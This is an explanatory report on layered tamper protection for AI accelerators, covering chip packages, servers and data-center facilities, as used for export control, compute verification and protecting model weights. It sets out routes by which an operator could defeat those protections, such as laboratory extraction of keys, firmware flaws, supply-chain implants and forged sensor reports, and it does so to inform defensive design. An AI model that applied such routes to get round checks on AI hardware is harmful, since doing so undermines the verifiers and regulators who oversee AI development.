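# Layered tamper protection for AI hardware: combining chip, server and facility defenses

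## What chip, server and facility protections do

Tamper protection makes equipment hard to open or alter, or shows that someone has done so. Payment terminals and smartcards rely on it. Researchers and legislators now want similar protection for AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large AI models.

An accelerator is a package of several pieces of silicon, with compute and memory dies mounted on an interposer, a thin slab of wiring that connects them. A server holds several such packages along with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling. Servers stack into racks, and racks fill the halls of a data center. The package, the server and the hall each have a surface that can serve as a tamper boundary, the physical surface inside which hardware is meant to be safe from undetected or unauthorized changes. These nested boundaries form three layers, called here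 the package, the server (including its tray or rack) and the facility.

Little of this protection exists yet for AI hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the research on hardware security concerns smartcards and small controllers. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed box around it has to release heat without giving an attacker a way in.

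The operator owns or runs the hardware, and the verifier needs assurance that nobody has altered it. The operator may be the attacker here, whereas in ordinary security the two are on the same side and are often the same organization.

### Why protect a chip against its owner

The most immediate reason for tamper protection is export control. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner describes the work of researchers who compared five ways of checking a chip's location. Only physical inspection and timing how long the chip takes to answer signals from trusted servers met their standards for security and accuracy. The timing method depends on tamper protection because the chip signs each answer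 with a private key. As O'Gara and colleagues note, an owner who can read that key can load it onto another device. That device can then stay at the approved address and answer for the chip after it has left the country.

A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". The House committee text of March 2026 defines the phrase broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware, physical security and on-site audits (quoted and criticized in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The version introduced in May 2025 would also require exporters to report credible evidence of tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In November 2026, negotiators were trying to add the act to the annual defense bill. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of chip-export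 measures to that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but none of this was law yet.

Domestic regulators face a similar problem. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. A counter on the chip could check those figures. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. A company that wanted to under-report its compute would have a motive to tamper with them.

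The stakes are higher between states, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating on an AI agreement will be tempted to cheat first. Each side therefore wants proof that the other is complying. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. The control regime they judge technically sufficient puts every relevant chip in a monitored facility and combines inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chip itself. If verification cannot give assurance, the regime requires the hardware to be shut down and kept off. Tamper protection helps only with chips inside such a regime. It does not help find undeclared facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

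Protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is a partial exception, because the operator usually wants them protected too. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI companies, plan for attackers comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and budgets of up to $1 billion. But these attackers come from outside or bribe their way in. The operator becomes a potential attacker when the weights run on somebody else's machines. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose that a developer could deploy a model in another country on approved devices that would run it without letting anyone extract it. The owner of those devices would have years of physical access in which to attempt extraction.

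### Secrets, limits and evidence

Protecting weights or a signing key means keeping them secret. Enforcing a license or a cap on computing power means preventing forbidden use. Verifying an agreement may require only evidence that lets the verifier find out later what happened.

The consequences of a failure depend on what the layer is for. If it is meant to prevent a model from being copied, a single breach can't be undone. If it is meant to prevent forbidden use, stopping that use late still helps, because the amount of use grows with the number of chips and the time they run. If it is meant to provide evidence, the evidence is useful only if someone examines it before the operator replaces it or explains it away.

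Hardware is tamper-resistant if it is hard to open or alter. For instance, a manufacturer might embed a server's components in a material that is difficult to work with, which makes modifying thousands of servers expensive. Hardware is tamper-evident if opening or altering it leaves traces that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal across the server's lid. Hardware is tamper-responsive if it detects an attack and acts at once. In the flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues, for example, an enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip does. Any attempt to open the enclosure erases the secret keys on both and, optionally, blows tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

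The word "tamper-proof" is common in this literature and deserves suspicion. O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for measures that put tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, so whether a measure qualifies depends on the attackers as well as the hardware.

Much of what a verifier learns about a chip comes from the chip itself. This evidence depends on the chip's root of trust, the component or key that all the other security checks assume is correct. In the H100, the root of trust consists of keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. The chip checks at start-up that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can then produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. A remote verifier can check the attestation's signature without trusting the server around the chip. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment,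 part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. In principle, a developer could use such an environment to show a regulator that a particular safety test gave a particular result, without handing over the model.

All of this depends on keeping the signing key secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign any statement and the signature will check out. Companies built the commercial versions of these features to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud provider's software, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the commercial threat models exclude all physical attacks. An attestation also covers only what the chip can measure, so it can be genuine even if someone has rewired the server around the chip. In November 2023, the press reported on assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards to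 data-center use by modifying parts around the chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite them as a reason to protect the whole system and not only the die.

### How capable is the attacker?

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts attackers into three tiers instead.

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Standard of protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial: a firm avoiding license costs or reporting duties | Mostly attacks on logic, such as altered firmware, disguised workloads or flaws in the license check | Cheating costs more than complying |
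| Well-resourced non-state: an organization in a permissive jurisdiction | Selected physical attacks with equipment on open sale, aimed at leaking a key or corrupting a check | Cheating costs more than complying |
| State: a government with specialized chip-analysis laboratories | Opening chips to read or edit their circuits; inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture | The attack leaves evidence that inspectors can later find |

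The last row is the controversial one. Ansari concedes that a state laboratory can defeat the protections of an individual chip. But a large training run needs thousands of chips, and editing or probing that many one at a time is economically implausible even for a very capable state. The protection therefore has to ensure that an attack big enough to matter leaves evidence, but it does not have to withstand every attack on every chip. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors cannot physically prevent a state from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of noticing. Ansari regards a backdoor that spreads through a whole production run as the more serious danger from states than attacks on individual chips.

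This standard is sensible for only some purposes. The scaling argument holds only if the attacker has to repeat the work on each chip. It fails for model weights, because the attacker needs to open only one device that holds the model. It also fails if the laboratory's work on one chip uncovers a flaw that defeats every device of the same design, which security engineers call a class break. The attacker may then spend almost nothing to defeat the ten-thousandth chip, even if the first cost millions.

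Evidence of tampering also deters only attackers who mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between attackers who spend little and are very averse to discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not care about discovery. Ansari's standard is made for a state that wants to stay hidden. A state that has decided to leave an agreement will break the seals openly, and then only resistance and response help, mostly by delaying it.

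Traces of tampering are useful only if someone can detect them. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find the circuit they want, but also harder for inspectors to find a malicious change. A broken seal on a server is easy to notice, but finding an altered circuit inside a chip package may require a laboratory and destroy the chip.

Petrie and colleagues want stronger protection than Ansari does, with enclosures that resist highly motivated states, because their devices are supposed to enforce rules automatically and not just report on them. They accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since verification can work with an enclosure that shows when it has been breached, but automatic enforcement needs one that keeps attackers out.

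### When the operator is the attacker

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades in facilities controlled by the party they are monitoring. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) compares a country's protection of its own nuclear material with the IAEA's monitoring of that country. The two use similar equipment, and Johnston and Maerli had seen people carry hardware and habits from one to the other with little thought. Domestic protection helps the owner of a building guard against thieves, spies and disloyal staff, whereas in treaty monitoring the owner is the suspect. The owner also holds the material, employs the guards, organizes the transport, and has a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. Johnston and Maerli call the idea that a site's own fences and guards can help to monitor its owner "fallacious".

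The same reversal applies to a data center. The draft SL5 standard requires entry vestibules with interlocking doors, at least two authorized people present at all times in the protected zones, and alarm responses within as little as five minutes. Each of these adds real work for a foreign intelligence service but none for the operator, because the guards and alarm staff answer to the operator. They may even help the operator, since a locked door also delays an inspector and a room that nobody can see into makes it easier to open a server undetected. The facility layer therefore protects against the operator only through what the verifier controls or can observe for itself.

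Even the verifier's own equipment is vulnerable, because a camera installed in the operator's building is alone with the operator most of the time. In 2003, Johnston and Maerli described protecting cameras in such surroundings as a largely unsolved problem. The verifier also cannot rely on secrecy, because the operator can insist on understanding and approving any device that comes into its building. The operator has honest reasons to do so, since the device might be unsafe or might be used for spying. A monitoring system for AI hardware therefore has to work even though the operator knows exactly how it is built.

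*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design for this condition, with taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data center. The taps compute hashes, short digital fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprints. Passive optical splitters copy the signal, so the design needs no processor that both sides have to trust. The verifier relies on something it can observe, but it still has to establish that no untapped wire leaves the building, which requires inspecting the walls and floors as well.

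Response times also differ. Domestic security expects a response within seconds or minutes, while evidence of a treaty violation may surface months later. A facility layer that relies on inspectors will often be slow. An enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it is fast, but it cannot detect that a truck has taken forty servers away. This is a reason to use several layers, provided that they are independent of each other.

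### Three attacks or one?

O'Gara and colleagues recommend defense in depth, reasoning that an adversary is less likely to get past several protections than one. This holds to the extent that the protections fail for different reasons. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea inside the server, where the processor that checks the AI chip should itself withstand physical attacks that get through the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply it to the makers of the hardware. They suggest nested enclosures, each designed and produced by a different bloc of countries, so that a backdoor in one does not open the next.

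Chip, server and facility protections can fail together if they share a weakness. Suppose that the chip package, the sensor on the server's lid and the camera in the hall all sign their reports with keys derived from the same root key. An operator who extracts that root key can forge all three reports without touching the camera. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event, flaw or attacker capability defeats several layers.

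The strength of layered protection depends on whether an operator that wants to alter the chip must carry out three separate attacks, each with its own skills, access and chance of discovery, or can defeat all three layers with one capability. This can differ between attackers. A company might need three separate attacks, while a state that has a chip laboratory, influence over the factory and the guards on its payroll might need only one.

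## Tracing attack routes and giving each layer a job

An operator that wants to tamper with a chip will look for the easiest route, and some routes bypass one or more of the three layers. A layer protects only against attacks that pass through it. Even a strong enclosure, for example, does not protect against an implant that was already in the server when the enclosure was closed. Designers therefore need to map the attack routes before deciding what each layer should do.

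### Drawing the diagram

Nuclear security analysts map attack routes with an adversary sequence diagram. In *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, Rodriguez (2007) explains the method for a training course at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The analyst divides the site into areas, from the land outside the fence to the target, and draws a protection layer between each area and the next. Each layer is a row of elements such as gates, doors and walls, and the attacker has to get past one element in every row. For each element, the analyst estimates how likely it is to detect the attacker and how long it will delay them. A typical facility has hundreds of routes. If the attacker also has to carry something out, any way in can combine with any way out, which squares the number.

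For an AI chip, the bottom of the diagram is the function being protected, such as the key that the chip uses to sign attestations. The levels above it are the inside of the package, the inside of the server, the hall and the outside world. The facility layer's elements include doors, the loading dock, the roof and the cable ducts. The server's elements include its lid, coolant fittings, and network and management ports. The package's elements include its own lid, the silicon on the back of the chip, and the electrical contacts. Each function needs its own diagram. The signing key should never leave the chip, but the weights of a large model travel between chips over cables, so an attacker who wants the weights has extra routes.

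Rodriguez lets the analyst delete a layer that offers little protection and merge the areas on either side of it. When the operator is the suspect, this step removes the operator's own fence, guards and badge readers from the diagram. It also merges the hall with the outside world, unless the verifier has its own seals, cameras or people there.

Rodriguez calls a route that skips a layer a jump. In his example, a storage vault shares one wall with the corridor outside the room that is supposed to surround it, so an attacker who goes through that wall never enters the room. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia exercise, the weakest route is a jump through a single vehicle door with a detection probability of 0.8, compared with a combined probability of 0.84 on the ordinary route. That jump only slightly lowers the attacker's chance of being detected, but some jumps in AI hardware skip all three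 layers.

### Routes that skip layers

Attackers can alter hardware before it is installed, either in the factory or in transit. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and cited in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021), the US National Security Agency intercepted equipment on its way to customers and added backdoors that the recipients had almost no chance of finding. A tamper sensor fitted later can even help to hide such a change. Many sensors compare the server's current state with a reference measurement from its first day, so an implant already present becomes part of the reference.

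Adding protection after manufacture leaves another gap. Petrie and Aarne warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that someone could divert accelerators before they receive the processor meant to check them. Putting the processor on the same die as the accelerator makes this much harder, because the factory then prints both from one mask.

An attacker can reach the hardware during a repair, when a technician has permission to open a server or take it away. This route passes through the facility and server layers without triggering an alarm. O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. Pairing blocks a swapped part, but not an original part that is altered and returned.

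**Firmware attacks** can take two routes, which belong on separate lines of the diagram because they face different layers of defense. In the first, an attacker exploits a mistake in signed firmware over the network, without touching the hardware. Secure boot, which checks firmware signatures at start-up, does not help here because the flawed firmware is signed. In the second, an attacker physically disturbs the chip so that it accepts unsigned firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot, and a closed server would at least obstruct it.

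An attacker can sometimes extract keys through a device's software interface without opening its enclosure. The usual example is the IBM 4758, a cryptographic coprocessor on a plug-in card that holds keys for a bank or similar customer. The card sat inside a tamper-responsive enclosure, and Staat and colleagues cite an analysis that found its physical security good. Researchers at Cambridge still extracted a key through the commands that the card's software accepted from the host computer, and a stronger enclosure would not have slowed them down. Any protected AI chip will need similar interfaces, since it has to receive work, accept updates and respond to the verifier.

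Flaws in firmware and software are also the most likely to cause class breaks, because devices of one design usually run the same code. Spending on the enclosure helps until these flaws become an attacker's cheapest way in. After that, only better code, simpler interfaces and the ability to install fixes will help.

An attacker can also rewire the server around the chip, for instance to feed false readings to the processor that monitors it. This attack has to get through the facility and server defenses but leaves the chip package intact.

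### Detection has to come early enough

A layer that lies on the route can still fail to matter, if its alarm comes too late. Nuclear sites judge this with three quantities: the chance of detecting the attacker at each step, the delay each barrier causes, and the time the response takes. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, defines the critical detection point as the last place on a route where an alarm still leaves the attacker with more work to do than the response needs. Detections up to that point count and later ones don't. If the useful detection points have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability of interruption is

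P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

A site's overall rating is that of its weakest route. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, turned this reasoning into a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an operator wants to extract a key from a chip in a monitored hall. The verifier's equipment detects an unauthorized entry to the hall with probability 0.5, and a sensor detects when the server is opened with probability 0.8. The operator has 50 hours of work left after entering the hall and 40 hours left after opening the server, most of it on the package.

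| Time the response takes | Alarm at entry, 50 hours left | Alarm at opening, 40 hours left | Probability of interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | In time | In time | 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 |
| 45 hours | In time | Too late | 0.5 |
| 60 hours | Too late | Too late | 0 |

With the 45-hour response, a better sensor on the server doesn't help. Raising its detection probability from 0.8 to 0.99 leaves the chance of a timely alarm at 0.5. A tougher package that adds ten hours of work after the attacker opens the server makes the server's alarm early enough again, and the chance returns to 0.9. Making the outer door take ten hours longer to get through would change nothing, because the attacker would spend those hours before the first alarm. Roughly, then, outer layers should detect attackers early, and inner layers should take a long time to get through.

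Delay and response times vary in practice, and the full EASI model accounts for this. In one attack from *Path Analysis*, the intruder has 164 seconds of work left at the last useful alarm, and the guards need 146 seconds on average to respond. The simple rule gives a probability of about 0.8 that the guards interrupt the attack. EASI gives 0.54, mostly because the guards' response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds, so they are often late. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises the probability to 0.88, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the fence then leaves it at 0.99.

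An attacker may take a route that the analyst left out of a single-route calculation. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, simulated 100,000 attacks on a hypothetical nuclear institute for each of several strategies. Attackers who knew the layout and picked the weakest route had a 0.83 probability of being interrupted. When an insider canceled both detection and delay at a point on the route, the probability fell to 0.73. Spending more didn't reliably raise the probability. One set of sensors costing about $19,000 gave 0.98, while designs costing $28,000 could score as low as 0.6.

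The fall from 0.83 to 0.73 seems small, but an operator can do more than an insider because it can cancel a whole layer by making entry routine. In the worked example, the operator's technicians walk into the hall every day, so detection at entry drops from 0.5 to zero. The result is then 0.8 with the 12-hour response and zero with the 45-hour response.

The response also differs from that at a nuclear site, where armed guards arrive and Matter multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards then win. A verifier has no guards to send against the owner of the building. It can have the device erase its own keys, which is nearly instant, stop accepting the device's attestations, which could take minutes or days, or send inspectors and complain. If the chosen response stops the misuse only seven times in ten, the 0.9 in the example becomes 0.63.

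If a layer's job is to provide evidence, a late discovery still helps as long as the evidence has survived. Both detections then count, so the verifier learns of the tampering with probability 0.9 even if it needs 45 hours to react.

### The package

Most large chips sit face down in the package, with their circuits toward the board and the back of the silicon toward the cooler. Laboratory instruments can observe the circuits through the back, so the package layer is a natural place to block access to it.

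Many chips leave the route through the back of the die open. AMD's notice *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* describes an optical attack that threatens the secrecy of configuration data in an older family of programmable chips. The attacker needs unrestricted access to the back of the die and the kind of equipment used in chip failure analysis labs. AMD treats such access as outside what those chips were designed to resist. It suggests that customers at higher risk consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, which would provide the protection at the server layer.

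AMD's newer approach builds protection into the chip. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a company announcement of November 12, 2026, the Versal TR chips have a second die with sensors that covers the whole back of the main die. The chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this second die. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

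These are embedded processors for uses such as defense and network equipment, not accelerators for training large models. The fastest reaches 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of what an Nvidia H100 can do. The difference matters because heat also leaves through the back of the chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and Petrie and Aarne point out that any barrier between chip and cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. AMD's design shows that a commercial chip can have such a shield, but it is still unclear whether one would work on an accelerator that gives off several times the heat.

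A shield on the package makes it harder to probe or edit the chip. It doesn't protect the wires outside, so data that leaves the package needs to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power. The shield also doesn't protect against flaws in code or tampering that happened before the factory attached it. It adds little to repair costs, because data centers replace faulty packages instead of repairing them.

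Retrofitting is the main drawback. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use in frontier development, for a total of roughly four to eight years.

*BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik, 2024) shows how to get part of the benefit from an existing chip. It used the programmable logic of an AMD chip to measure the electrical impedance of the chip's power supply network, which changes when someone opens the package to expose the silicon. This method detected the change at a range of temperatures. An ordinary AI accelerator has no programmable logic to spare for such a circuit, so its designers would still have to plan for one.

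### The server

The established way to protect a box of electronics is to wrap it in a mesh of fine conductors. Drilling or cutting the mesh changes its resistance or capacitance, and a monitoring circuit then erases the keys. IBM's later 4767 coprocessor combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors and holds the highest rating under FIPS 140, the main US standard for such devices. According to Staat and colleagues, a mesh takes many delicate steps to make, nobody can open it and close it again, and one around a whole server would have to survive years of aging without false alarms.

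Monitoring circuits need power even when the server is in a truck or on a shelf. O'Gara and colleagues note that protection that stops when power is lost would be a weakness. Two possible solutions are a battery and an enclosure-derived key. With the second, the device measures tiny irregularities in the enclosure's mesh each time it starts and computes a secret key from them. If someone has drilled through the enclosure since the last start, the measurements and the key will be different. This computation can take seconds, which is too slow to catch an attack on a running server, so after computing the key, the same circuitry can switch to watching for changes.

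Losing such a key disables a chip only if it also deprives the attacker of something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne observe that the attacker then needs only one clean copy of that firmware, perhaps from a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer, to revive every chip it has opened. The leaked firmware would cause a class break even though the enclosure had worked each time.

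Radio sensing can detect intrusion without a protective wrap. Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case and recorded how radio waves bounced between them, a pattern that changes when an object enters the case. In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. In a running Dell server, with fans turning and the temperature changing, it reliably detected 1 mm needles at a depth of 40 mm over ten days. Owners can add the antennas to existing servers and take a new reference measurement after a repair.

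Ten days is a short test for equipment that has to last for years, and a two-processor Dell server is an easier setting than an AI server. The signal may also be too weak in some corners of the case to detect tampering reliably. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. The original design assumed that an attacker could not predict how an intrusion would change the signal, but a determined attacker could learn this by cloning or simulating the server, then inject a signal that hides the change. An operator hardly needs a clone, because it has many identical servers to practice on.

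Their remedy is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, which the sensor can switch into different patterns. As long as the current pattern is secret, the attacker can't tell which signal to forge. The panel is also meant to let the sensor use a narrower band of radio frequencies. With 7 GHz of spectrum, the system detected a thin needle at all 250 test positions in a desktop computer, but with 20 MHz and no tuning, it missed 77% of them. Random reflector patterns reduced the misses to between 36% and 70% at the same bandwidth, so the choice of pattern matters a great deal.

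Götte and Scheuermann have proposed a mechanical alternative that spins the mesh around the protected electronics. An attacker can't work on a fast-moving surface, and stopping it sets off the alarm, so a simpler mesh is good enough. The idea suits a small key-storage module better than a liquid-cooled tray of accelerators, whose pipes and cables would have to pass through the spinning mesh. The bearings also wear out.

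Sealed servers are all awkward to cool. Petrie and Aarne sketch several options. Air could flow through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight line of sight into the enclosure. Coolant pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat at the boundary. Somebody still has to build these ideas and test them by attacking them.

The size of the enclosure is the other big choice. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack and need less customization for each type of chip. But breaching a larger enclosure exposes more chips, and its larger surface has more room for flaws. An attacker who wants 10,000 chips has to open 10,000 enclosures if each holds one chip, but only 139 if each holds a rack of 72 chips.

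Repair also gets harder as an enclosure holds more accelerators. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing attention in a given year and that failures are independent. The chance that a sealed enclosure must be opened within the year is then 5% with one accelerator, 34% with eight and 98% with 72. Each repair requires an authorized opening, which is one of the attack routes on the diagram. The alternative is to install spare accelerators and leave the dead ones in place. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is simpler in Nvidia's racks, which connect chips through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where a dead chip disrupts the routing of data.

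Therefore, only the server layer can protect both the chip and the wiring around it, but it also interferes most with running a data center.

### The facility

At the facility, the usual tools are seals, cameras and control over who and what goes through the doors. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) reviews what nuclear inspectors use. A seal on a door or latch shows whether someone used that opening, but not whether an attacker drilled through the side of the cabinet, so the cabinet has to reveal damage as well. The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets, which makes repairs easier to spot. Its camera housings can have optical fibers in the walls that stop transmitting light if cut.

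These methods get harder to apply as the protected volume grows. An inspector can examine a small seal closely, but not the whole surface of a wall, and the backs and undersides of fixed equipment may be out of reach. Ordinary work also leaves scratches that somebody has to explain. For whole rooms, Smartt and Gastelum describe special coatings, heat imaging that shows whether a wall is intact, and microwave or infrared sensors that detect people. A person can enter and leave a room without altering it, so the sensors that detect people need a log that the operator can't alter.

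Inspectors can design their own cabinets as they like, but an operator may refuse to let anyone paint or modify its racks. Inspectors can check the facility's metal enclosures with eddy-current readings, which detect cutting, drilling and rewelding and don't require modifying the enclosure.

Facility measures have almost no effect on cooling and are by far the easiest to retrofit. Petrie and Aarne think that seals and continuous video would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centers usually have cameras already, though the verifier would need control over the footage. These measures complicate repairs, because someone must authorize, record and check every technician's visit. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that people have defeated older seals, but argue that it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without being noticed. This is a reason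 to use the facility layer to detect large-scale tampering and missing servers, but not to rely on it to protect any single chip.

### Does an outer enclosure keep tools away?

Petrie and Aarne argue for nesting enclosures. Altering the logic on a chip takes advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rebuilds circuits at microscopic scale, and an outer enclosure makes it harder to get that equipment to the chip. If this is right, the package protects the chip better with a server layer around it than it would alone.

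A laboratory instrument among the racks would be hard to hide from even a modest camera system, but this only helps if the attack has to happen in the hall. An operator can instead take the server, still in its enclosure, to a laboratory. There the attacker has to get through the enclosure only once, with every tool available and no inspector about to walk in. The enclosure still slows the attacker down, and it can still erase the keys if it has its own power, but it no longer keeps the tools away.

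In the worked example, the server's alarm cannot reach the verifier from inside a shielded laboratory, so its 0.8 drops out of the calculation. If the verifier's checks at the exits catch an unauthorized removal with probability 0.3, again an illustrative number, the route through the laboratory scores 0.3. The route through the hall still scores 0.9, but the site's score is that of its weakest route, 0.3. A more expensive server enclosure would not raise that score unless it reliably destroyed the keys by itself.

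Keeping tools away is therefore a job for the facility layer, which has to detect when a server is removed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should regularly send an "all OK" signal and that someone should investigate any that fall silent. Removing a server would then raise an alarm, provided the operator could not explain every silence as a repair. The verifier may not know where the laboratory is, but it can reject anything the missing chip signs from then on. This protects the verifier from forged reports but does not protect model weights stored in the server.

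The verifier also benefits when an attack requires many chips. One missing server could pass for a repair, but 1,250 missing eight-chip servers, the number needed to reach 10,000 chips, could not. The argument for an outer enclosure is therefore fairly good when an operator has to alter many chips by hand, but weak when one chip is enough, as is Ansari's argument about scale.

It is unclear how long the enclosure would last in the laboratory. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost of defeating each further device is hard to estimate. That cost affects whether tampering on a large scale is worthwhile. At an illustrative $1 million per device, altering 10,000 chips one by one would cost $10 billion, and buying or building undeclared chips might well be cheaper. At $1,000 per device, it would cost $10 million, which a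 state could easily afford.

### Routes against layers

In this table, "yes" means the attacker has to cross the layer. The facility counts as a layer only where the verifier controls the sensors or the records.

| Route | Package | Server | Facility | What the route calls for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the server in the hall and attack the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early detection, then more delay than the response needs |
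| Take the server to a laboratory | Yes, against the best tools | Yes, but the alarm may not get out | Once, on the way out | An account of every server; distrust of missing ones |
| Rewire the server around the chip | No | Yes | Yes | Encryption of data that leaves the package |
| Alter a server during an authorized repair | Only if the change is inside the package | Opened with permission | Crossed with permission | Component pairing; a check before the server returns to use |
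| Alter the hardware before installation | Only if the change comes after packaging | Only if the enclosure is already closed | No | Checks on manufacture and transport |
| Disturb the chip so that it accepts unsigned firmware | Depends on the design | Yes | Yes | Start-up checks that resist interference |
| Exploit a flaw in signed firmware | No | No | No | Outside review and the ability to install fixes |
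| Misuse a permitted software interface | No | No | No | A small set of commands, tested for harmful combinations |

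## Estimating how much protection the layers add together

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an operator's route crosses all three layers and that the operator has a 0.1 probability of defeating each one. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. The product is right only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an operator who has defeated one layer is no more likely than before to defeat the next. The rule that always holds is

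P(all three) = P(F) × P(S given F) × P(C given F and S)

where F, S and C stand for defeating the facility, the server and the chip package. Say the operator gets past the facility layer by learning to forge the verifier's sensor reports. The same trick may work on the server's sensors, so P(S given F) could be 0.5, and the last factor could be 0.8. The result is then 0.04, forty times the simple product, even though each layer considered alone still fails only one time in ten.

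Without knowing how the failures are related, an analyst can only give a range. All three layers can't fail together more often than the strongest one fails, so the upper bound is 0.1. The lower bound is zero, which applies if some layer always stops whatever gets through the others. A claim of 0.001 therefore rests on an assumption about how the failures are related, and the true probability could be up to 100 times higher.

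The 0.9 probability of interruption calculated earlier for a monitored hall relied on the same assumption. If the server's sensor misses only operators that the entry sensor also missed, the probability falls to 0.8, the same as with the server's sensor alone.

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have the same problem with backup pumps, and their simplest tool for it is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, β, that affect every component at once. For three layers that each fail with probability q,

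P(all three) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q = 0.1 and one tenth of failures shared, this gives 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. That is roughly eleven times the product rule's result, and nearly all of it comes from the shared term.

| Illustrative case, with each layer failing at 0.1 | Probability that all layers fail |
| --- | --- |
| Three layers, no shared failures | 0.0010 |
| Three layers, 1% of failures shared | 0.0020 |
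| Three layers, 10% shared | 0.0107 |
| Four layers, 10% shared | 0.0101 |
| Three layers, 5% shared | 0.0059 |
| Three layers, 50% shared | 0.0501 |

When a tenth of failures are shared across layers, adding a fourth layer barely reduces the risk, while halving the shared fraction cuts it by almost half. Adding a fourth layer is the better choice only if the shared fraction is already below about 2%.

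Reactor analysts can estimate such fractions from records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe US regulators' method, which counts how many components each recorded failure disabled. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failures in a group of two disable both pumps. The figure is about 1.5% when the cause is a design error and 3.5% when it is environmental, such as fire or debris. New data are becoming scarcer, because the number of common-cause failures in the US database fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020.

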